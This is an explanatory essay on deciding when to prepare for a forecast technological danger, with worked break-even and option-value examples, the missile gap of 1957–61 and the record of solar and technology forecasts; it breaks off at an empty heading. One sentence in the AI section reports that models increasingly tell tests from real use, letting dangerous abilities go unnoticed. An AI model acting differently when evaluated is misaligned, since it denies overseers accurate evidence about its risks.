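# Deciding when to act on a technology trend before the capability it predicts exists

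## The choice between acting early and waiting for evidence

People who guard against dangerous technologies often have to decide whether to act before the danger exists. Analysts can measure how a technology has improved and assume the trend will continue, a method called trend extrapolation. They may predict a harmful capability, such as a computer that breaks today's encryption or an AI model that helps a novice make a biological weapon, years before anyone can demonstrate it. Preparing early takes money and effort, which may be wasted if the forecast is wrong. A demonstration would settle whether the capability is possible, but waiting for one may leave too little time to prepare.

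A decision about when to act can go wrong in two ways. In a false alarm, people take costly action for a capability that never arrives, arrives much later than forecast, or is much less dangerous than forecast. In late action, people start preparing too late to finish by the time the capability arrives. It can be hard to tell afterwards which decisions were good, because money is spent and no disaster follows both after a false alarm and after preparation that worked.

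In AI, safety researchers, their funders and regulators face this choice. Researchers can build tests and safeguards for a capability before any model has it. Funders can pay to train specialists. Regulators can hire technical staff, write standards and require companies to report incidents. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with guidance from more than 100 experts, also describes measures that help a society absorb shocks, such as stronger critical infrastructure and tools for detecting AI-generated content. Some of these measures are useful even if the forecast is wrong, since a hospital with well-defended computers is also safer from ordinary criminals.

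How soon a preparation has to start depends on its lead time, which is the time from the decision to begin until it protects people. A chatbot filter may take weeks to add, while a new field of research may take a decade to build.

### The break-even probability

Suppose that preparing costs C and that, if the capability arrives, the preparation averts a loss of A. Let p be the probability that the capability arrives. Preparing then has an expected value of pA − C, and doing nothing has a value of zero on the same scale. So preparing is the better choice when pA is greater than C, which means when

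p > C/A.

The break-even probability is C/A, where C is the cost of preparing and A is the loss that preparing would avert. If C is 10 and A is 100, in the same unit, the break-even probability is 10%. If the probability of the loss is 12%, preparing has an expected net benefit of 100 × 0.12 − 10 = 2.

Someone can think a capability will probably never arrive and still be right to prepare for it. Anyone who prepares for a capability with a 12% chance of arriving should expect to waste the money 88 times in 100, so a single false alarm is weak evidence that the decision was bad.

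The alternative to acting now is usually to wait and reconsider, not to do nothing forever. Suppose that next year's evidence will settle whether the capability is coming, and that preparing then would still cost 10 but would avert only 40 of the loss because it starts late.

| | Capability arrives | Capability does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 100 − 10 = 90 | −10 |
| Wait, and prepare only if the evidence calls for it | 40 − 10 = 30 | 0 |
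| Never prepare | 0 | 0 |

Acting now is worth 100p − 10, as before. Waiting is worth 30p, since nobody spends anything if the evidence shows no danger. Acting now is better when 70p is greater than 10, so the break-even probability rises to 10/70, or about 14%. At 12%, acting now is worth 2 and waiting is worth 3.6. The value of waiting is what a decision-maker gains by keeping the choice open until better evidence arrives.

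If late preparation averts a loss of B, and B is larger than C, the break-even probability is C/(A − B + C). Averting a loss of 70 would raise it to 25%, and averting 90 would raise it to 50%. A long lead time lowers it again. If preparation that starts next year will finish too late to avert anything, waiting is no better than doing nothing, and the break-even probability falls back to 10%. The planning rule for replacing encryption before quantum computers can break it makes this kind of comparison between lead time and arrival date.

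The example depends heavily on the assumption that the evidence arrives on time. If it has only an even chance of doing so, and late preparation averts nothing, waiting is worth 15p instead of 30p, and the break-even probability drops from about 14% to just under 12%. The other large assumption is that nobody can undo early action. If the decision-maker could recover half of the 10 on learning that no danger was coming, the break-even would be below 8%. If they could recover all of it, acting early would be better at any probability.

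The calculation also relies on three smaller assumptions: early preparation always works, it does no harm of its own, and a loss of 100 is exactly ten times as bad as a loss of 10. For a capability without precedent, the inputs are guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. For example, halving A doubles the simple break-even from 10% to 20%.

### Option value and the two kinds of irreversibility

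Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) derives the value of waiting from a choice between keeping a virgin redwood forest for recreation and opening it to clear-cut logging. If the authorities preserve the forest this year, they can still permit logging next year, but they cannot get the forest back once it has been logged. As long as they are unsure of the costs and benefits and expect to learn more, the reversible choice has an extra value, which economists call option value.

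Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later applied similar reasoning to business investment. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) describes a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At a 10% interest rate, the expected revenue is worth $1,100 today, so building now has an expected net gain of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected net gain of $386 in today's money. Building now is profitable, but the firm should wait because being able to decide next year is worth an extra $86. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build immediately, since the revenue lost by waiting would outweigh the value of learning next year's price. Pindyck adds that irreversibility matters less when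 the possible delay is shorter or more costly.

Waiting has value only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting and is still free to act afterwards, as Fisher showed in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). Waiting can help because choosing after the facts are known gives, on average, a result at least as good as choosing beforehand on the averages. Fisher treated the option values from the forest and the factory as equivalent, but Traeger's *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014) separates them. The forest version measures what learning is worth to someone who has already held off, and the factory version measures the net gain from holding off. In the worked example at 12%, the first is 3.6 and the second is 1.6, because holding off means giving up a gain of 2.

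Option value favours protecting the forest, because logging is irreversible, but it favours delaying the factory, because the spending is irreversible. A society preparing for a dangerous technology faces both kinds of irreversibility. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes the same conflict in climate policy. Power companies cannot recover what they spend on scrubbers, which is a reason to wait. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, which is a reason to act now, even when the costs exceed the benefits in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

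Whether the risk of irreversible damage outweighs the risk of irreversible spending is an empirical question, and economists have disagreed about it. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer's earlier finding that delaying emissions cuts by ten years would lose very little. He still concludes that the irreversible losses from climate change justify irreversible spending to limit it. The economist Charles Sims describes a common result in the literature, that sunk costs and political inflexibility often have the larger effect and so favour weaker policy. He then revisits that result for the case of a tipping point that sets off irreversible damage.

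In AI, the effects of both waiting and acting early can be hard to reverse. Bengio and colleagues note that once a developer releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, nobody can recall it. A law restricting such releases may also stay in force after the evidence no longer supports it.

In most models of investment, more uncertainty is a reason to wait. *Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, a theoretical paper on projects that take time to build, confirms this for projects that take little time. When the build time is long enough, however, the profit level at which a firm should invest first rises with uncertainty and then falls, so past some point more uncertainty is a reason to start sooner. The result concerns firms seeking profit, and whether it applies to defences against a rare disaster is an open question.

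### The precautionary principle and the Collingridge dilemma

Regulators have an older answer to uncertain harm, the precautionary principle, under which they need not wait for proof of harm before they act. Its wordings differ a great deal. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, which a meeting of environmentalists issued in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The Rio wording is compatible with a break-even calculation, since whether a measure is cost-effective depends partly on C. Under the Wingspread wording, a threat of harm is enough to justify action, however small p is and however large C is.

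The main objection to the strong version of the principle, raised in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003), is that it gives no direction. Every action carries some risk, and so does inaction, so a regulator who applied the principle consistently would have to forbid everything. Cutting fossil fuel use, for instance, may lead a country to build more nuclear plants, which have dangers of their own. Sunstein argues that the principle seems usable only because people notice just some of the risks. They do this partly because they fear losses more than they value gains, and partly because they focus on a bad outcome and forget how unlikely it is.

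Defenders of precaution answer that the risks on the two sides are often far from equal. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* gives the example of saving energy to avoid drilling offshore oil wells, where drilling risks catastrophic harm and saving energy carries no appreciable risk. This reply is fair when the risks are that unequal, but it still requires someone to compare them, which is much of what Sunstein wants.

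Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) offers a narrower principle. When a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. To apply this to the worked example, suppose a first step costing 2, perhaps a pilot project or a trained team, would let preparation that starts next year avert 80 instead of 40, for the same further cost of 10. Taking the first step and then waiting is worth 70p − 2. That beats plain waiting when p is above 5% and full preparation now when p is below about 27%, so between those values it is the best of the three choices. The advantage depends on finding a first step that costs little and shortens the lead time, and not every preparation has one.

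The British historian of science David Collingridge was more pessimistic about waiting. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify controls. Later they can see the harms, but by then businesses and users depend on the technology and resist change. This is called the Collingridge dilemma. In the example, B shrinks as the evidence accumulates.

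Edward Parson, who examines the dilemma in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, finds a related problem in work on fisheries by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters. When nobody knows how large a catch a fishery can sustain, political pressure tends to favour the larger catch. Estimates of a technology's dangers could be skewed in a similar way, because the people with most at stake in the technology are often the ones who know most about it, and they have reason to give a low estimate.

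Parson nevertheless judges the dilemma to be real but not disabling. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they made manufacturers clean them up, but the controls did catch up, partly because the pollutants were familiar even where the engines were new. Letting controls lag like this works only where the damage builds gradually and does not suddenly become irreversible. Nuclear power, which Collingridge saw as the clearest case of the dilemma, has a far better safety record than its critics expected. Parson credits redundant safety systems and a small number of sites with competent operators. He lists risks from diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities among those that societies have managed less well, a description that closely fits general-purpose AI.

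### The evidence dilemma in AI

Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work or even do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious damage.

The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that mitigation might become impossible if policymakers waited, for instance after a sudden leap in abilities. The 2026 edition adds that early measures might do harm or become entrenched, which makes it harder to treat a premature rule as a one-time loss. Neither edition recommends a policy or gives a probability at which to act.

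Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap," meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict what an AI model will do in the world. Benchmarks often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, which could cause a false alarm. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. The value of waiting depends most on the assumption that next year's evidence will settle the question. The evaluation gap weakens that assumption, because tests are the obvious source of better evidence.

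Some developers have tried to reduce the dilemma by deciding in advance how they will respond to evidence. They choose a trigger, which is an observation that sets off a planned response. They may also make an if-then commitment, a promise to put a specific safeguard in place if a model reaches a specific level of ability. This lets them delay some of the work, but they still have to start early enough to have the safeguard ready when the trigger occurs.

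*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's research plan for artificial general intelligence, addresses some risks now and defers others until there is enough evidence to study them. It acknowledges that early work may go into safeguards that prove infeasible, disproportionate or unnecessary, but it rejects waiting to observe severe harms before mitigating them. It defends deferral partly on the grounds that AI abilities do not usually jump when the inputs to development grow steadily, so weaker forms of a capability should appear before the dangerous one. The paper also says overall progress may accelerate. A safeguard that takes two years to build needs two years of warning, and faster progress would shorten the time between the early signs and the dangerous capability.

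## The missile gap of 1957 to 1961

In the late 1950s many American officials expected the Soviet Union to gain a large lead in long-range missiles, and the United States sped up its own weapons programmes partly for that reason. The lead, known as the missile gap, never existed. In mid-1961 the Soviet Union had four launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), rockets that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. American forecasts for that date had reached the hundreds.

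The alarm began on 26 August 1957, when the Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States relied on the bombers of its Strategic Air Command to deter an attack, and an ICBM could reach their airfields with only minutes of warning. In November the Security Resources Panel (1957), a group of outside experts often called the Gaither committee, warned President Eisenhower that by 1959 the Soviet Union might be able to attack with ICBMs, against which the bombers would be almost defenceless. The panel recommended increasing the planned first American ICBM force from 80 missiles to 600. It also complained of having "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities.

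The panel's report drew on an estimate by the scientists Herbert York and Jerome Wiesner that the Soviet Union would produce thousands of missiles within a few years. Wiesner also sat on the panel's steering committee. Thirty years later, York conceded that the estimate was "quite wrong" and that he had known little about the Soviet programme, according to a 2015 book by Annie Jacobsen quoted in *BLUF (bottle line up front)* (2022).

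### How the analysts arrived at 500 missiles

The intelligence agencies jointly wrote the official forecasts in documents called National Intelligence Estimates. They made their largest overestimate in December 1957, in the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). They had detected four launches from a new Soviet test range, two of which carried satellites. Judging partly from Soviet tests of shorter-range missiles, they thought the Soviets would need 20 to 50 test flights to produce a usable ICBM and could have the first ten missiles ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959.

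The analysts looked at Soviet industrial capacity to judge how quickly the country could go from ten missiles to hundreds. They assumed a programme of 500 missiles, with production rising to about 40 a month, and put the cost of deploying them at $2.2 billion to $3.5 billion, which the Soviet economy could afford. They estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 missiles about a year after the first ten, and 500 after two or three years.

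The analysts said that they had picked the figure of 500 "arbitrarily" and had no direct evidence that Soviet factories were preparing to make ICBMs in quantity. They also had no series of deployed missiles to extrapolate, so they relied on their belief that the ICBM was a major Soviet objective and that Moscow would therefore find the resources. This was a weaker basis for a forecast than trend extrapolation.

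In August 1958 the agencies moved the date for 500 missiles to 1961 or 1962. A footnote to that estimate, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published in *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, explained that the numbers measured Soviet capacity and did not predict what the Soviet Union would build. The warning had little effect on public debate. In 1959 the secretary of defense, Neil McElroy, told Congress that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

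Counting test flights gave the analysts their first good check. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal CIA history, describes a panel of missile experts who expected the Soviet Union to fly 20 to 30 more tests between November 1958 and July 1959. By late August it had flown 15. The panel judged the programme "deliberate" rather than a crash effort, but still allowed for 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

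In February 1960 the agencies began to forecast what Soviet leaders would choose to build, instead of what their factories could produce. They calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 would very likely cripple American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. Only a crash programme could produce that many, and they saw no sign of one, so they forecast 140 to 200, as the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* records. The limits of that range still depended on factory output, and Parkinson and Potter trace the low figure to one plant and the high figure to two.

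The table compares the forecasts with the number of launchers that American analysts later established. The first two rows count missiles, and the rest count launchers.

| Date of estimate | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Capacity for 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1962 | No figure |
| August 1958 | Capacity for 500 in 1961 or 1962 | No figure |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450; Air Force 640 |
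| August 1960 | From about 50 (Army and Navy) to about 200 (Air Force) | Army and Navy 200; CIA 400; Air Force 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100; Army and Navy "a few"; Air Force at least 120 | 150–300; Army and Navy 100–200; Air Force 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25; Air Force about 50 | 75–125; Air Force about 250 |
| Actual | 4 | 91 |

The Air Force thought that Soviet leaders wanted decisive military superiority and that the other agencies were missing hidden launch sites. By August 1960 the estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, attribute part of the disagreement to each service expecting the estimates to affect its share of the defence budget. The Air Force operated the bombers and the ICBMs, so it had the most to gain from high estimates of the Soviet threat. The Army and Navy stood to gain from low ones, so the fact that their estimates were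 the most accurate is only weak evidence that they reasoned better.

Politicians also took up the dispute, and John Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 election. In *Of myths and missiles*, Day rejects the common story that officials withheld information about it from him until he took office.

### How photographs settled the question

The CIA's U-2 spy planes could photograph only parts of the Soviet Union. Eisenhower suspended the overflights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, because the Soviets were protesting and he hoped for an arms control agreement. The overflights ended when Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960. That spring the agencies had reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations and confirmed only one, the known test range.

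Eisenhower had approved a reconnaissance satellite, Corona, in February 1958. According to Bird and Bird, it first worked in August 1960, on the fourteenth attempt, and that flight returned more usable photography than all 24 U-2 flights together. They point out that a single picture of a launch site would have proved that some missiles existed, but to prove that there was no large force, the analysts had to look almost everywhere it could be.

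In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, also reported that the Soviet ICBM force was practically nonexistent. He said the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been bluffing when he boasted in 1959 that missiles were in mass production.

By September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of more than half the area where ICBMs were most likely to be. They had identified three launch complexes, all unfinished, and ruled out many suspected sites. In the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), they cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. They concluded that Soviet leaders had probably decided around 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBM, which was too cumbersome for wide use, and to develop a smaller successor.

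Their new forecast for mid-1963 was 75 to 125 launchers, and the actual number was 91. They based it on construction they could see, an allowance for sites they had missed, and a building time of 18 months to two years. The Air Force, which still relied more on its view of Soviet aims, forecast about 250.

### The American response and its cost

Eisenhower treated the Gaither committee's proposals with caution. The committee estimated that its most urgent measures would cost $19 billion over five years, and that a further set, including fallout shelters and stronger air defences, would cost $25 billion. The entire annual defence budget was $38 billion. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), Eisenhower said that a group sitting in the Kremlin would probably adopt the entire programme, but that his government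 could not. The $44 billion total therefore shows how much the committee would have spent on safety and should not be taken as the cost of the false alarm.

Bird and Bird report that after the Soviet successes of 1957 the US government started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Some of this spending would have happened anyway, since the United States was already developing two ICBMs. It deployed its first ICBM unit in 1959, and by 1961 it was well ahead of the Soviet Union. Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defense that year, said in a 1967 speech that the United States had built up its missiles to hedge against a Soviet expansion that was only theoretically possible. With better information, he said, it would not have needed so many.

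McNamara also argued that each side's build-up drove the other's. The clearest example is Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba in 1962. *Airpower and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, attributes the decision mainly to the American lead in long-range missiles. But Khrushchev gave two reasons in the memoirs it quotes, protecting Cuba and evening up the balance of power, so the American build-up was probably only one of the causes.

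The case that the American build-up provoked a Soviet response is weaker for the Soviet Union's own ICBMs. Design work on the smaller missile was under way by 1958 and construction of its launch sites began in 1959, which suggests that much of the growth to 91 launchers would have happened without an American build-up. It is harder to say how much of the larger Soviet expansion later in the 1960s responded to the number of American missiles. Khrushchev's boasts also helped provoke the American programmes that left the Soviet Union behind.

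The simple break-even formula leaves out the rival's reaction. In the earlier example, preparing costs 10 and averts a loss of 100. Suppose that a rival who had no plans to build sees the preparation and starts building, causing a further 20 of damage. The total loss from a false alarm is then 30 instead of 10. Preparing is worth 100p − 10 − 20(1 − p), and the break-even probability rises from 10% to 25%. It would be higher still if a rival who was already building also sped up. Anyone weighing early action in the AI rivalry with China has to estimate the chance and size of a similar reaction from China.

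### What better information is worth

Besides acting and waiting, a government can pay for better information, as the United States did with Corona. Suppose that in the same example the chance of a large Soviet force is 50%, and that photographs costing K would show whether it exists. Ignoring provocation, preparing without the photographs is worth 40. With immediate photographs, the government can prepare only if the force exists, which is worth 0.5 × 90 − K, or 45 − K. The photographs are therefore worth buying for less than 5, which is the loss from a false alarm multiplied by the chance of one. If provoking a rival raises that loss to 30, they are worth up to 15.

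Perfect information is worth up to C(1 − p) to someone who would otherwise prepare. It is worth up to p(A − C) to someone who would otherwise do nothing, because it prevents a missed threat. Information is worth most at the break-even probability, where the two amounts are equal. In the example, that maximum is 9, nearly the cost of preparing. Information is worth little to a decision-maker who is almost certain either way.

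Whether to wait for the photographs depends on how long they take as well as what they cost. If they take a year and preparation that starts then averts only 40, waiting is worth 15 − K, far less than the 40 from preparing now. The government may do better to prepare now and order the photographs at the same time. If it can save half of the 10 that preparation costs on learning of a false alarm, this plan is worth 42.5 − K, so the photographs are worth buying for up to 2.5.

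This is closest to what the United States did. The Gaither committee had recommended better intelligence along with more missiles, and Eisenhower approved Corona three months after its report. But Corona had a lead time too, and a firm answer took more than three years. By then, the period the committee thought most dangerous had passed. The answer came too late for the decisions of the late 1950s, although Bird and Bird credit it with giving a basis for revising weapons purchases in 1962 and 1963.

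Studying the old evidence harder would not have been a good substitute. In February 1960 Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile branch, reported that doubling or tripling the number of analysts would probably not speed up progress much over the next year or two.

### Whether the planners were right to hedge

Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates at the CIA, wrote a defence of them in February 1961, included in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Kent called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal" and would have preferred to give no numbers. But the ICBM was the one threat that the United States could not answer, and defence planners needed something to work with. The analysts also had reason to distrust a lack of evidence because, according to the introduction to David (2020), in *Starting to Crack a Hard Target*, American intelligence had missed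 practically every important Soviet breakthrough of the period, including the first ICBM tests and Sputnik. Because a nuclear attack would be so destructive, even a small probability of one could justify expensive preparation.

That is a good reason to prepare for a large Soviet force, but not to predict one. The agencies could have said that 200 launchers were possible and worth insuring against, but that a much smaller number was more likely. Instead they forecast that the Soviet programme would provide 140 to 200. A planner who adds a safety margin to a forecast that already includes one will prepare for too large a force.

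The agencies also gave too little weight to the lack of evidence for a large deployment. Inlow estimated that one would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of work on that scale. In the August 1960 estimate, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the Army's intelligence chief objected that the agencies were overestimating because they dismissed this negative evidence as insufficient. His objection had merit even though the search was incomplete. For example, if a large force has a 50% chance of existing, and a search has a 50% chance of finding it if it exists, then finding nothing should lower the probability that it exists to about 33%.

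A few years before the missile gap, American officials had feared a Soviet lead in bombers that turned out not to exist. In a January 1961 speech that Weapons and Warfare quotes, Eisenhower said that the missile gap "shows every sign of being the same".

Some of the Gaither committee's proposals were sound however many missiles the Soviets had. The committee wanted to keep bombers ready to take off, spread them over more airfields and improve the warning radars. Its director, Robert Sprague, privately told Eisenhower that on a recent day relatively few bombers could have taken off in time to escape a surprise attack, which Soviet bombers could already carry out. The case for increasing the first ICBM force from 80 to 600 depended much more on the forecast, and the increase was more likely to provoke a response. Missiles take years to build, so there was reason to order some early, but a smaller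 first order with the capacity to expand might have allowed the decision on a larger force to wait until the photographs arrived.

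## Solar power costs and the record of technology forecasts

Most forecasters of solar power predicted far too little progress, even though they had decades of price data. The analysts behind the missile gap, who forecast far too many missiles, had no series of deployed missiles to extrapolate. Solar panels cost $256 in 1956 for each watt they could produce in full sunlight, and $0.82 in 2013. After inflation, the price fell by a factor of about 2,330, according to *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015). From 1980 it fell by about 10% a year on average.

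Governments plan climate policy partly with integrated assessment models, which are computer models of how the economy, the energy system and the climate affect each other. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, compared 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams with what happened to the cost of building solar systems between 2010 and 2020. On average the teams projected a fall of 2.6% a year, and none projected as much as 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over a decade the difference compounds:

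| | Yearly fall | Cost in 2020 of a system that cost $100 in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | $77 |
| Most optimistic projections | Just under 6% | About $54 |
| Actual | 15% | $20 |

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, also overestimated the future cost of solar power. Its 2010 forecast for 2020 was more than four times the actual cost, according to *Solar's Future is Insanely Cheap* (Naam, 2020). Naam's own 2011 forecast was lower, but still more than twice the actual cost.

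Forecasters underestimated installation too. The world's output of solar energy grew by an average of 44% a year for 30 years, a doubling time of just under two years, and Way and colleagues found that the IEA and the modelling teams had systematically projected less. Newer forecasts have come closer. BloombergNEF's early-year forecasts have averaged about 10% below actual installation since 2011, according to the trade publication pv magazine. Sudden price changes remain hard to predict. The magazine also describes a comparison of 40 studies, none of which predicted the plunge in solar prices after the cost of polysilicon, the raw material for most panels, collapsed.

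Modellers call their results projections rather than predictions because they show what would follow from certain assumptions. That is a fair defence of the models, but a weaker defence of anyone who used them to judge what a switch to clean energy would cost. Way and colleagues plotted the IEA and model costs from the scenarios with the strongest climate policies and the fastest innovation, and even those costs were too high.

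### Moore's law and learning curves

Forecasters have two simple rules for extending a cost trend. The first, Moore's law, began as Gordon Moore's prediction of how many transistors would fit on a chip. In its general form, a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. The second, Wright's law, dates from 1936. Under this rule, the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. A graph of this relationship is called a learning curve.

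Suppose the cost of solar panels falls by 20% with each doubling of total production. If total production grows by 44% a year, it doubles every 1.9 years and the cost falls by about 11% a year, close to the historical rate. If total production grows by only 10% a year, doubling takes more than seven years and the cost falls by about 3% a year. A model that assumes slow growth will therefore project slow cost reductions, even if its learning curve is right.

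Many of the energy models contained assumptions of this kind. They used Wright's law, but on its own it could produce projections in which solar deployment grew faster than seemed physically or politically possible. The modellers therefore capped the growth rate or set a floor below which the cost could never fall. Actual costs have repeatedly fallen below those floors, and Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence to justify them. They also point to a 2010 forecast of 2020 solar costs, based only on Wright's law, that was far more accurate than any projection from the IEA or the models at the time.

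While production grows at a steady rate, the two rules give nearly the same forecast. In tests on historical data, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one rule forecast too high or too low, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount. The forecasts diverge when production growth slows, as it does once most potential buyers have the product. Moore's law then predicts the cost will keep falling at the old rate, while Wright's law predicts a slower fall.

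### The expected error of a trend forecast

Farmer and Lafond worked out how wrong a forecast from Moore's law is likely to be. They treat the natural logarithm of the cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when the cost is falling, and n(t) is a random shock with a standard deviation of K. The shocks are permanent, so an unusually bad year raises the expected cost in every later year.

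A forecaster who looks τ years ahead faces two sources of error. The future shocks add up to a variance of K²τ. The forecaster also has to estimate μ from m years of past changes, and that estimate has a variance of K²/m. Any mistake in it grows in proportion to τ, which adds K²τ²/m. The variance of the forecast error is therefore

K²(τ + τ²/m).

For solar panels, K is about 0.15. With 20 years of data, a ten-year forecast has a variance of 0.15² × (10 + 100/20), or about 0.34. The standard deviation is 0.58, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 in cost. If μ is −0.10, close to the solar record, the central forecast for a panel that costs $1 today is 37 cents in ten years. The price then has roughly a two-thirds chance of being between 21 and 66 cents.

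To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond used the cost records of 53 technologies, including transistors, chemicals and beer. From each possible past date, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead using only the previous five yearly changes, which produced 6,391 forecasts. The squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted, probably because shocks in neighbouring years tend to go in the same direction and so accumulate faster than independent shocks would. A version of the model that allows for this matched the errors well, although Farmer and Lafond had chosen the strength of the correlation to fit those same errors. In the solar illustration, this version widens one standard deviation from a factor of 1.8 to about 2.2.

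Someone deciding when to prepare cares more about dates than about costs. Dividing the error in y by the yearly rate of decline in y gives a rough estimate of the error in years. With the wider error, the solar price in year ten could easily be the price the trend line predicts for year two or year 18. Transistor costs were noisier, with a K of 0.24, but they fell by about 39% a year. The same calculation gives a cost error of a factor of 3.5 and a timing error of only about two and a half years. When costs fall quickly, a trend can therefore be useful for predicting dates even if its cost forecasts are poor.

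The error model also gives a probability to compare with the break-even. In the solar illustration, the central forecast is a 63% fall in ten years, but there is about a 22% chance of a fall of 80% or more, which is what happened to solar systems between 2010 and 2020. The break-even in the first worked example was 14%, and above that, acting now was better than waiting a year. A planner with those costs who needed to be ready for an 80% fall should have started preparing, even though a smaller fall was more likely. Someone who treated the 2,905 projections as the full range of possibilities would have given an 80% fall almost no chance.

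### How old technology forecasts scored

Most technology forecasts state that a certain device or ability will exist by a certain date, rather than extending a series of past prices. Researchers who have checked such forecasts report success rates from 14% to 76%. The rates vary largely because the researchers counted success differently.

In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) examined 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale, and about 45% of the forecasts averaged "Okay" or better, which counted as accurate. These included the widespread use of computers in business. Human hibernation was among the worst failures. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the forecasts. In *Evaluation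 of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) interprets this as severe overconfidence.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a stricter test based on dates. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted year, so a ten-year forecast had to be right to within three years. About 38% of forecasts of up to ten years succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones.

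Mullins, one of the same researchers, later applied the 30% rule to 435 forecasts of ten years or more, which covered population and the economy as well as technology (*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, 2018). Of these, 35% succeeded, compared with an estimated 21% for random guesses. Forecasts that extrapolated numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, and forecasts from expert opinion 16% of the time. This favours trend extrapolation, but the forecasts came from few sources. Almost all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, and the numerical forecasts came from three documents, whose success rates ranged from 20% for one on agriculture to 68% for one on space technology.

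The highest score comes from Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists whether each technology existed. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. A technology counted if it had passed tests as a working system, was on sale or was in experimental use anywhere in the world. A technology that arrived 15 years early still counted as a full success, so this test is much easier than the 30% rule.

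| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, for 2000 | Average expert rating of "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Event within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% up to ten years; 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, of ten years or more | Same 30% rule | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, for 2020 | Technology exists by 2020, with partial credit | 0.76 on average |

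In two of the studies, forecasts about information technology did better than others. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in other fields. He attributes this to the costs of computing and communications, which were already falling steadily in 1967 and so gave forecasters a trend to follow. Kott and Perconti found average scores of 0.87 for sensing, computing and communications and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour.

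### Weaknesses of the record

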